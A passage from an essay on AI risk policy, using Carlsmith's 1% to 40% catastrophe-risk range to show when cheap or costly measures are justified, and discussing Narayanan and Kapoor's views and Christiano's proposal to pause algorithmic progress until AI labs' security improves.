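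Suppose two policies would each remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe. The first is cheap enough that you would accept its cost to lower the risk by 0.05 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the risk is at least 0.5%. Carlsmith's whole range of 1% to 40% is above that threshold, so you don't need a better estimate to decide. The second is so expensive that you would accept its cost only for a reduction of two percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 20%. That threshold falls inside Carlsmith's range, so you would need a narrower estimate to decide.

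Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, so the two sides should be able to agree on some of the less burdensome ones. They disagree most over measures like a worldwide halt to advanced AI, whose supporters need much better evidence than they would to justify a safety test.

Christiano's proposal falls somewhere in between. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough, and admits that few people agree with him. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. A pause could cost the companies a great deal, but the case for it doesn't depend entirely on the chance of a takeover. Someone who thought that chance was almost zero might still support a pause to stop a rival country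 from stealing the research.
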